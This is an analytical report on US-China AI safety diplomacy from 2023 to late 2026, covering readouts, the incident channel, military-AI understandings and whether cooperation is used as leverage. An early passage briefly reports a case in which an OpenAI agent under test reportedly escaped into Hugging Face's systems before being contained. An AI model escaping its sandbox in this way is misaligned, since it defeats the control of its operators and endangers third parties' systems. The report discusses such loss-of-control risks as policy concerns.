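# US-China talks on AI safety: why they have been hard to sustain, and how diplomats have dealt with cooperation used as leverage

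## What the talks are for, and what the complaint about leverage says

US-China talks on AI safety take place between the two governments and between experts from the two countries. They cover the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence: serious accidents, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and misunderstandings that could lead to a military crisis. The governments held one official meeting on the subject in 2024, then none for two years, and took it up again in 2026. American officials complain that China treats work on shared dangers as a favour that it can trade for concessions or withdraw. Chinese officials and scholars answer that the United States asks for help with safety while it harms China's interests elsewhere, above all through export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced chips, chip-making tools and some AI models.

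The reason for the talks is that companies in both countries build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and borders do little to contain the harm these models can cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, points out that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere if someone misuses it. Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a case from this year in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. During a test, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on computers by itself) reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Nobody in China suffered from this, so the case is better evidence of help across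 borders than of damage across them.

A mutual-benefit issue is a problem that both countries gain from addressing, whatever else they disagree about. Orbital debris and epidemics are older examples. The two governments need not care about the problem equally, and over AI they may not. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. If McGuire is right, this explains much of the trouble with the talks, because the side that wants a solution less can ask for something in return for cooperating.

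### The risks that officials and experts want to discuss

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the coming talks as an effort to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The term covers terrorists, criminal gangs and anyone else who doesn't act for a government. Xiao also sees preventing misuse by these groups as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Neither government has to give up its own capabilities to keep these groups from getting them.

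The two forms of misuse that come up most often are cyberattacks planned or carried out by an AI model and the use of AI to help make biological weapons. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that concern about cyberattacks rose in both capitals after the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model that showed unprecedented cyberattack capabilities, in April 2026. Tsinghua CISS describes the worry about biological weapons as a fear that small groups, or even individuals, might gain abilities that once only advanced state laboratories had.

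Loss of control is a different kind of danger, in which a model does something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. It does not require a malicious user. Chinese leaders raise this danger publicly. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

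The talks also cover AI in nuclear and other military decisions. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and wants the two sides to look for red lines both can accept. McGuire doubts that the 2024 understanding will extend to anything else, because both countries want the advantages of AI for themselves in every other military field.

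Several of these dangers also carry a risk of being misread. A faulty warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and Xiao notes that a government might have little time or information to tell the difference.

The two governments may not be able to make progress on all of these subjects. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of China talks and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve topics for value and for the chance of meaningful progress. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave better than even odds of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to close security holes in open-source software. The participants in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is small and drawn mostly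 from the professional circle of Kimmel, a former US diplomat, but the former officials' doubts are worth remembering when an AI expert calls some form of cooperation obviously in both countries' interest.

### How a dialogue works

The heads of state authorize the talks, but ministries then have to decide who goes and what they may say, which takes time. In May 2026 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two heads of state had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026) reported that China expected to need another month of internal consultation to settle which ministries would send officials.

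Bessent, a finance minister, leads the AI talks for the United States. China's Ministry of Commerce said in September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same negotiators therefore handle both AI safety and tariffs. This gives the AI talks access to people close to both presidents, but also makes it very easy to trade one subject against another.

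Diplomats sort talks by who is in the room:

- Official talks (Track 1) take place between governments. The participants speak for their states and can commit them.
- Semi-official talks (Track 1.5) bring officials together with private experts. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity, so they can try out an idea without owning it.
- Unofficial talks (Track 2) involve only private experts, such as scholars, think-tank staff and retired military officers.

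Unofficial talks cannot bind anyone, but they can start earlier and last longer than official ones. The American think tank Brookings has run a dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The dialogue could also take up questions on which the governments did not yet have positions. Such dialogues sometimes produce a text, such as the consensus document published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), in which American and Chinese participants recognised that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". A negotiator can later reuse such wording, knowing that people on the other side have already accepted it.

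After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the two often differ. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese readout called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. "Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official name for all AI since that month. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese government kept using "AI". The name matters less than what the dialogue will cover. Bessent said he expected it to include the testing of models before release, but China's public summary listed no such item, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,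 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A point that appears in only one readout may be only what that government hopes for.

### Exchange, statement, agreement

People who argue about whether the talks can succeed often have different products in mind, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

In an exchange of information, each side tells the other something without promising anything about its future conduct. The obvious subject is evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. There is nothing to verify, and either side can stop at any time. The drawback for each side is what the other learns. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping the whole dialogue at this level, as a "non-negotiated exchange of technical best practices".

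A political statement goes further, because both governments publicly declare a principle or an intention. It has no legal force, and a government that breaks it suffers mainly in reputation. Examples include the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and the 2015 pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the 2015 pledge short-lived and unenforceable. The pledge depended on judging each government's intent, and neither trusted the other to do that.

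A binding agreement creates legal obligations, and when those obligations restrain something dangerous, the parties normally want a way to check compliance. The classic example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most kinds of nuclear test. Compliance is harder to check for AI. McGuire considers an agreement limiting China's AI development impossible to verify at present, and R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* notes that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which navies could count when they limited their fleets between the world wars. The institute favours talks without a signed agreement because it fears that an exchange will lead to commitments the United States would regret.

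The incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September 2026 is a line for warning the other government of a serious AI accident or attack. It does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it carries information but only works if both sides have promised to use it.

These differences matter when judging accusations of bad faith. A government may refuse a treaty but still cooperate in other ways, or it may attend every meeting and exchange pleasantries without cooperating.

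### The American complaint, in three parts

*Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) quotes Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, on this complaint. He said the perception on the American side is that its diplomats try to separate out common concerns such as climate, space debris and biological risks, but China "chronically subordinates" them to its wider manoeuvring against the United States.

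This report uses "instrumentalised cooperation" to mean work on an issue of mutual benefit that one side offers, sets conditions on or withdraws to gain something elsewhere. It is a special case of issue linkage, which means making agreement on one subject depend on another. Linkage is ordinary in diplomacy and often the only way to reach a deal. American officials object to its use on problems they believe China has its own reasons to solve. They usually want insulation, an arrangement meant to keep one set of talks going whatever happens in other disputes.

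The complaint bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them proves little about the others.

*China suspends cooperation to punish.* China broke off several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Kimmel adds earlier pullbacks, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. Establishing the claim requires the sequence of events, preferably with China's stated reason, and some evidence that the work had not already stalled. Motive is harder to establish, because Chinese citizens died in Belgrade and in the collision, and a government may break off contact in anger, or because its public expects it to, without calculating what it will gain by doing so.

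One form of the complaint is that China demands concessions in return for cooperation, usually "chips for safety", an easing of export controls in return for work on AI risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 meeting in Geneva, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. McGuire gives the same account. Both accounts are American, and they describe a grievance. Showing that China made its cooperation conditional would require evidence of a demand, a refusal, and what China did next. In September 2026, the United States proposed the incident channel and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and China agreed within a week. That is some evidence against the claim in its strongest form, but it is not conclusive.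 The two countries also extended a trade truce and advanced tariff cuts at the same summit, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), so China could have received a concession elsewhere in the package.

*China uses talks to gain technology or prestige and delivers little.* McGuire holds that Beijing sees AI safety dialogues as a route to the technology it needs to catch up. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Drexel had suggested something milder, that taking part might buy China time. Testing this complaint would require a record of what knowledge passed to the other side, what each government promised, and what it then did. Outsiders rarely get to see such a record. Kimmel also allows that both governments may have reasons to "talk but do nothing", for instance to look responsible.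 If so, the complaint is true of China but applies to the United States as well.

The first and third claims are also hard to reconcile. If talks bring China technology and standing, then China loses something by walking out and should do so seldom. Both claims could still hold for different talks or at different times, but anyone who makes both about the same dialogue at the same time needs to explain how they fit together.

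### The Chinese answer

The first part of the reply is that cooperation cannot be separated from the relationship as a whole. Xiao writes that progress in official talks will probably depend on a minimum of mutual confidence, and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Xiao presents this as a condition for progress, but an American negotiator may see it as a demand for concessions in return for talks, and both readings are reasonable.

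Washington uses cooperation as a weapon too. Bessent said that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading in AI, and that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Jeannette Chu, formerly the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended dialogue because it shows Americans where China's vulnerabilities are and how to exploit them, Chow reported. McGuire wants a dialogue that covers only safety and excludes export controls, while the United States uses those controls to apply "maximum pressure". To Beijing, that looks like tying the talks to export controls while refusing to discuss the controls. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai asks instead for reciprocity, and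 says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines, according to AI Safety in China.

The reply is better evidence that American officials also seek advantage from the talks than that the two sides are doing exactly the same thing. Export controls hurt China, but imposing them is different from halting work on a shared danger to extract a concession. A closer parallel would be the United States suspending safety talks to win something on trade.

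Whoever has to run such a dialogue, or judge one, faces a set of practical tasks. The two countries have met most of them before, over space debris, epidemics, climate, narcotics, nuclear safety and military hotlines:

- recognising leverage, and telling it from ordinary friction;
- choosing a subject on which both countries really run the risk;
- getting accidents reported;
- setting the agenda and matching the delegations;
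- answering a demand for payment or a threat to walk out;
- deciding what safety knowledge to share with a rival;
- building an incident channel that someone will answer;
- keeping contact when the governments stop talking.

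## The official AI talks from 2023 to December 2026

American and Chinese leaders or senior officials discussed AI at seven meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. Only the Geneva meeting was about AI alone. Five were meetings between the two presidents, who also had trade, Taiwan and foreign wars to discuss, and one was a round of trade talks. Presidents decide whether to meet mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI, so whether a summit goes ahead is weak evidence of how the AI talks are going.

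### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House, both leaders affirmed that government experts from the two countries should meet to address the risks of advanced AI systems. Chinese officials call this the San Francisco consensus. The two governments held the first of these talks six months later.

The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Chhabra and Center brought officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the chip export controls. The Chinese delegation list included officials from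 the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, although Americans later complained about who actually came.

Each government published its own readout. The Chinese one appeared on a Foreign Ministry WeChat account, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, translated it.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
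|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professionally, and constructively" |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other issues |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| Global rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations |
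| Next step | Open lines of communication | Carrying out the San Francisco consensus |

Both governments used a meeting on shared risks to air a grievance. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, note that the White House spokesperson did not explain what she meant by China's "misuse" of AI. They mention China's surveillance system, which uses AI to watch streets and track people through their phones. The background to China's grievance was the American chip controls and an order by Biden restricting American investment in Chinese AI. The American complaint was closer to the announced subject, since misuse is an AI risk and a chip embargo is not. But it concerned the Chinese government's own conduct, so Chinese officials were unlikely to hear it as an invitation to solve a common problem.

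One phrase in the Chinese readout helps explain how export controls came up. In the English translation, the two sides discussed "other issues of mutual concern", but the Chinese original is closer to "other issues of concern to each side", which lets either delegation raise any issue that concerns it.

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement, project or new rules, and neither readout gave a date for a second round. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table" and argues that calm discussion was valuable in itself, given how bad relations were. That is fair, but a first meeting like this is useful mainly if it leads to a second.

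### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

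This is the most specific commitment in the record, but it is unclear whether the Geneva meeting led to it. AI Safety in China says that the Geneva dialogue "produced" the agreement. However, the agreement came six months after the meeting, and neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons or military AI. Officials may have discussed the subject in Geneva and left it out of the readouts, or they may have settled it through another channel, in which case the best result of the period owed little to the dialogue on AI.

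The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the use of AI in early warning, targeting or conventional war. The two governments included no way to verify compliance.

### Twenty-eight months without a second session

The next official session on AI took place in September 2026, twenty-eight months after Geneva. The gap spanned two American administrations, the second of which took office in January 2025.

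In 2024 both governments said they wanted to continue the talks. The White House's Geneva readout called open lines of communication an important part of "responsibly managing competition", and Geopolitechs had reported an agreement to hold a second round. No second round took place before Biden left office. The reasons have to be inferred. Geneva had left no working group or draft text, so a second round would have had to start from nothing. The two governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. In Geopolitechs' reading, China treated it as part of building a steadier relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risk. The American election in November probably made a second round less likely, since Chinese officials had little reason to put effort into talks with a team that might be gone in months.

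There is only indirect evidence of what Biden's officials wanted their successors to do. In their readout of the Geneva talks, they supported keeping communication open, and two months before leaving office they obtained the nuclear statement. Both suggest that they thought AI was worth pursuing with Beijing.

The Trump administration did not pursue a safety dialogue at first. Geopolitechs describes the new government as "relatively lukewarm" about the idea and says that the real bargaining over AI concerned chip export controls and computing power. Trump's remarks to Fox News in May 2026 support this. Asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said they had talked about it, but that this was hard to do "when we are competing with each other".

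Some influential people in China seem to have wanted the talks to resume. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for their revival at Davos in January 2026. A month later Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither spoke for the government, and their remarks do not show that Beijing would have accepted an American invitation in 2025. However, neither AI Safety in China nor Geopolitechs reports that China suspended the talks. On this evidence, the gap is a poor example of China withholding talks as punishment, and American indifference explains more of it, at least after January 2025.

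### The restart in Beijing, and what Mythos had to do with it

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China announced the new dialogue first, through Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun on 19 May. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. The US side confirmed the dialogue in interviews, though Trump's confirmation was half-hearted. When Fox News pressed him on guardrails, he answered "That could be", but he also said "we want to have some guardrails".

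Bessent was much more definite. AI Safety in China reported that he counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment.

In April, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos, whose cyberattack abilities alarmed both governments. Evidence from both countries connects the model with the restart of talks. In a CNBC interview, Bessent spoke of a "step function jump" in capability with Mythos, predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google, and then discussed the coming talks with China about guardrails. In Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected foreign policy think tank, published an essay on 13 May that used Mythos as its example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. Its researchers warned that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and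 other crises, and wrote that only China and the United States had the means to lead a response.

Within days, an American cabinet member and a leading Chinese institute had both pointed to Mythos. The order of events suggests that the model had more effect in Washington, because Zhao and Fu had asked for cooperation before its release and most of the change after April was on the American side.

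This argument still rests on timing. Bessent mentioned Mythos while describing how quickly American companies were improving, and did not say that it was the reason for the talks. The summit is another possible explanation. The two presidents had several meetings planned for 2026 and needed things to announce at them, and a dialogue on AI was easy to agree to. The schedule and Mythos probably both contributed, with Mythos making AI safety a more natural subject for an announcement. Trump's attitude to guardrails seems to have changed least. In September he said he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, on the day he met Xi, he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi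 calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The dialogue resumed under a president who had not been persuaded of the case for restraint, which limits what it can be expected to produce.

### New York, 20 September

Bessent had thought that talks could start within four to eight weeks. They started about eighteen weeks after the summit.

The Chinese government said little about the talks in advance. On 4 September Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the preparations, that officials were arranging a dialogue on AI safety risks for the middle of the month. Three days later, asked to confirm the plan and describe China's hopes for it, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI. *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, includes both the Reuters report and her response.

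The session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during consultations on trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive", but its single sentence on AI records only that the two sides discussed it. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents.

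The leaders of both delegations in 2026 were far more senior than those in Geneva in 2024. They were also economic negotiators rather than the diplomats and security officials who had run the Geneva talks.

### Washington, 24 and 25 September

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week and held talks with Trump at the White House on 24 September. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026) is the Chinese account, written for the state news agency Xinhua. According to this account, Xi said the two countries could compete in AI but had even more room to cooperate, and that each should use its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He proposed that they continue the dialogue, discuss risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse, and he said humans must keep control of the technology. In the same account, Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity and the two countries should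 keep talking about it and cooperate more.

The White House published the outcome late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the relevant passages from both. They contain three points:

- a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology;
- a bilateral communication channel for incidents;
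- a next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

The two passages are nearly identical, except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence." After the Geneva talks, each government described the day in its own terms. This time the negotiators had evidently agreed on the wording, which was progress, even though it commits the two governments to little.

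The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. A session in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. The White House also wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it. According to both texts, the governments had agreed to set up the incident channel but had not yet done so. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

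The September outcome was an agreement to exchange information and a plan for a warning line. Nothing in these passages commits either government to limit what its companies build or release. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, CBS News reported. Analysts still thought the working groups it created could help keep disputes from escalating.

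### Waiting for the November round

According to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was ready to keep communicating with the United States through the AI dialogue and other frameworks. He also repeated the position China had taken in Geneva, that the United Nations should be at the centre of global AI governance. The two countries were therefore no closer on that issue after the two-year gap.

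Ten days later, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning advised the reporter to ask the Chinese department responsible, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a bulletin from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. The ministry had chaired the Chinese side in Geneva, but by October its spokesperson would not or could not give a date, which fits with the economic team having taken over the dialogue.

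The exchange also showed that people count the new dialogue's meetings differently, as one or none, depending on whether they include the New York session. China's Ministry of Commerce had called that session the "first dialogue" on AI, and both governments had spoken of a "next" exchange. The Bloomberg reporter, however, assumed that the dialogue had yet to meet.

Bessent set out American expectations on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times reported that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which does not necessarily mean that the dialogue would meet there.

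### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the 2026 APEC summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting with hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, and counted it among the trip's major achievements. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He added that competition between the two countries would not affect this. AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

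If China accepts this account, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, because it covers military force in general and not only nuclear weapons. That would also be evidence against McGuire's prediction that the nuclear understanding would not spread to other military uses. But Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. A drone that selects its own target makes a military decision, but a single drone strike is hardly a major military action. He also spoke of humans being "involved", while the Lima statement required human "control". A commander who takes a few seconds to approve an AI system's list of targets is involved, but may control very little.

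The Chinese readouts do not confirm the understanding. Xinhua's English report includes Xi's general call in November to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Xi had also spoken of human control over AI in Washington in September, before anyone claimed a military understanding, so his November remark cannot count as a veiled confirmation.

In the fuller Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Trump lists "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, among the fields in which the two countries should cooperate more. Xinhua's writers used the American term when reporting Trump's remarks and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's. Although they included Trump's view of AI cooperation, they did not mention a military agreement. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship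 of strategic stability", which could still include a commitment on military AI.

The silence could have a harmless explanation. Chinese readouts are selective, and the People's Liberation Army may object to publishing a limit it has not examined. Or Xi may have repeated his general point and Bessent heard something more specific. Until China publishes an equivalent sentence, or both governments put one in a joint text, the understanding is one side's description of a conversation. American officials should be careful about building on it, since their Chinese counterparts can deny it without contradicting anything their government has published.

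### Two American measures shortly before meetings

The autumn was also a rough test of how easily other disputes can break up the talks. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The New York session still took place twelve days later, and Xi's state visit went ahead as planned.

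On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. In the same period, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. A reporter asked Mao Ning on 16 November whether that agreement would affect the presidents' meeting. According to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, she criticised closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, then said the two sides remained in touch about the meeting, without linking the two subjects.

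These cases suggest that China does not always walk out when the United States harms its technology companies. They also show that Washington did not think it had to hold back new restrictions to protect the meetings. Xiao's advice to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue may be sensible, but both meetings went ahead even though Washington did not follow it.

The test has serious limits. The first is that the meetings were about more than AI. In Washington, the two governments had a new trade arrangement to announce. In Shenzhen, according to the Chinese readouts, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, a statement that Beijing values. China therefore had good reasons to attend whatever it thought of the AI talks. A stand-alone meeting of AI experts would have been much easier to cancel, but none was on offer.

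The American measures may also have been too mild to provoke a walkout. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence after the November restrictions, and that they had placed few orders for it. Taiwan seems to be a more dangerous subject. In the Shenzhen readout, Xi warned of major disruptions to the relationship only over Taiwan, and the ruptures of August 2022 also began with Taiwan. Two meetings survived disputes over technology, but they are little guide to what would happen after an American arms sale to Taipei.

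A government can also retaliate without cancelling a summit. It can attend and then put off scheduling the working session, which outsiders might mistake for slow administration. Chip restrictions continued after Shenzhen. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary page *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) carried a headline about the US adding Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, to its export blacklist. If the November round of the AI dialogue was delayed, measures like this could be the reason, but so could a crowded calendar.

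Both cases tested only China's tolerance of US measures. The United States faced no comparable Chinese measure in those weeks, although Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. It is unknown how Washington would treat the dialogue after a serious attack using such models.

### The position on 5 December 2026

The November round remains unconfirmed, but it would be premature to say that the governments missed the deadline. The Chinese readouts of Shenzhen record no session of the dialogue, and Bessent did not claim one in the remarks AsiaOne carried. Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, written five days after the summit, still describes the next dialogue as set for November and gives no sign that it had taken place. The governments may have met quietly in the last week of the month. They may also regard the presidents' own conversation as the promised "exchange",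 since the September texts do not specify who had to attend or for how long.

The incident channel is at a similar stage. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have trade issues to settle, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. The same negotiators will have to divide their attention between these issues and AI. The summit is still the next obvious opportunity for the two governments to announce a date for the dialogue, and for China to confirm or correct Bessent's account of what Xi agreed to in Shenzhen.

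## Telling whether cooperation is being used as leverage

The clearest case behind the American complaint dates from August 2022. Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taiwan on the 2nd, and on the 5th China's Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures against the United States. The ministry cited her visit, although most of the cooperation it stopped had nothing to do with Taiwan.

### The eight measures and how long they lasted

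China cancelled three military contacts and suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022) gives the Chinese announcement alongside a translation. The Chinese text also distinguishes between the two, using a verb for the five civilian items that means to stop for the time being. The table shows the number of months from 5 August 2022 to the next known meeting, call or flight.

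| Measure | China's term | First contact afterwards | Months | What the United States gave for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talks | Cancelled | Video call, 9 September 2024 | 25 | Nothing known |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | Pentagon meeting, 8–9 January 2024 | 17 | Nothing known |
| Maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | Honolulu meeting, 3–4 April 2024 | 20 | Nothing known |
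| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | Charter flight, 30 March 2024 | 20 | Nothing known |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | No firm date | Unknown | Nothing known |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | Ministers' meeting in Vienna, 18 February 2024 | 18 | Nothing known |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | Working group, 30 January 2024 | 18 | An end to sanctions on a Chinese police forensic institute |
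| Climate talks | Suspended | John Kerry's visit to Beijing, July 2023 | 11 | Nothing known |

The seven gaps with a known end range from 11 to 25 months, with a median of 18. The end of the eighth gap, in legal assistance, is hard to date. Yang (2024) reported in *Fugitive on wanted list repatriated to US* that the United States sent two suspects to China in June 2024 and China handed over a wanted American in July. If those handovers count as legal assistance, the gap was about 22 months and the median for all eight is 19.

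Some of the other dates are also uncertain. The Associated Press (2024) could not establish when China began accepting deportees again. The earliest flight that an advocacy group detected was on 30 March, on a jet that normally seats 14. *Ties Stabilize While Negative Undercurrents Deepen* (Gupta, 2024) reports the Vienna meeting between China's minister of public security and the US homeland security secretary, but the ministers may have met before their officials did any work together.

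Several of these channels were barely in use when China closed them. The defence policy talks had last met in September 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2024). The maritime safety group, where officers discuss avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, had last met by video that December, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). ABC News' *US deports 116 Chinese migrants in first 'large' flight in 5 years* reported the summer 2024 flight as a revival of large deportation flights, which had lapsed well before Pelosi's trip. DEA's *Tenth Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group in Shanghai, China* (2024) reports that the group's November 2024 meeting was its first since 2018.

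The theatre commanders, who run each country's forces in a region, may never have spoken before 2024. Taipei Times (2024) reported that Chinese authorities described a call that year as the first ever, although CBS News called it the first for several years. If the Chinese description is right, the talks between theatre commanders that China cancelled in August 2022 had never taken place, and the cancellations ended less contact than China's list suggested.

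The eight cases are also not independent, because one decision stopped all the work and one summit, at Woodside in November 2023, restarted most of it. The White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024) calls the narcotics group a "key outcome" of that summit, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) describes the commanders' call as a "deliverable" from it. The dates in 2024 differ mostly because officials took longer to arrange some meetings than others. Events unrelated to Pelosi's visit, such as the U.S. shooting down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, also worsened relations and probably lengthened most of the gaps.

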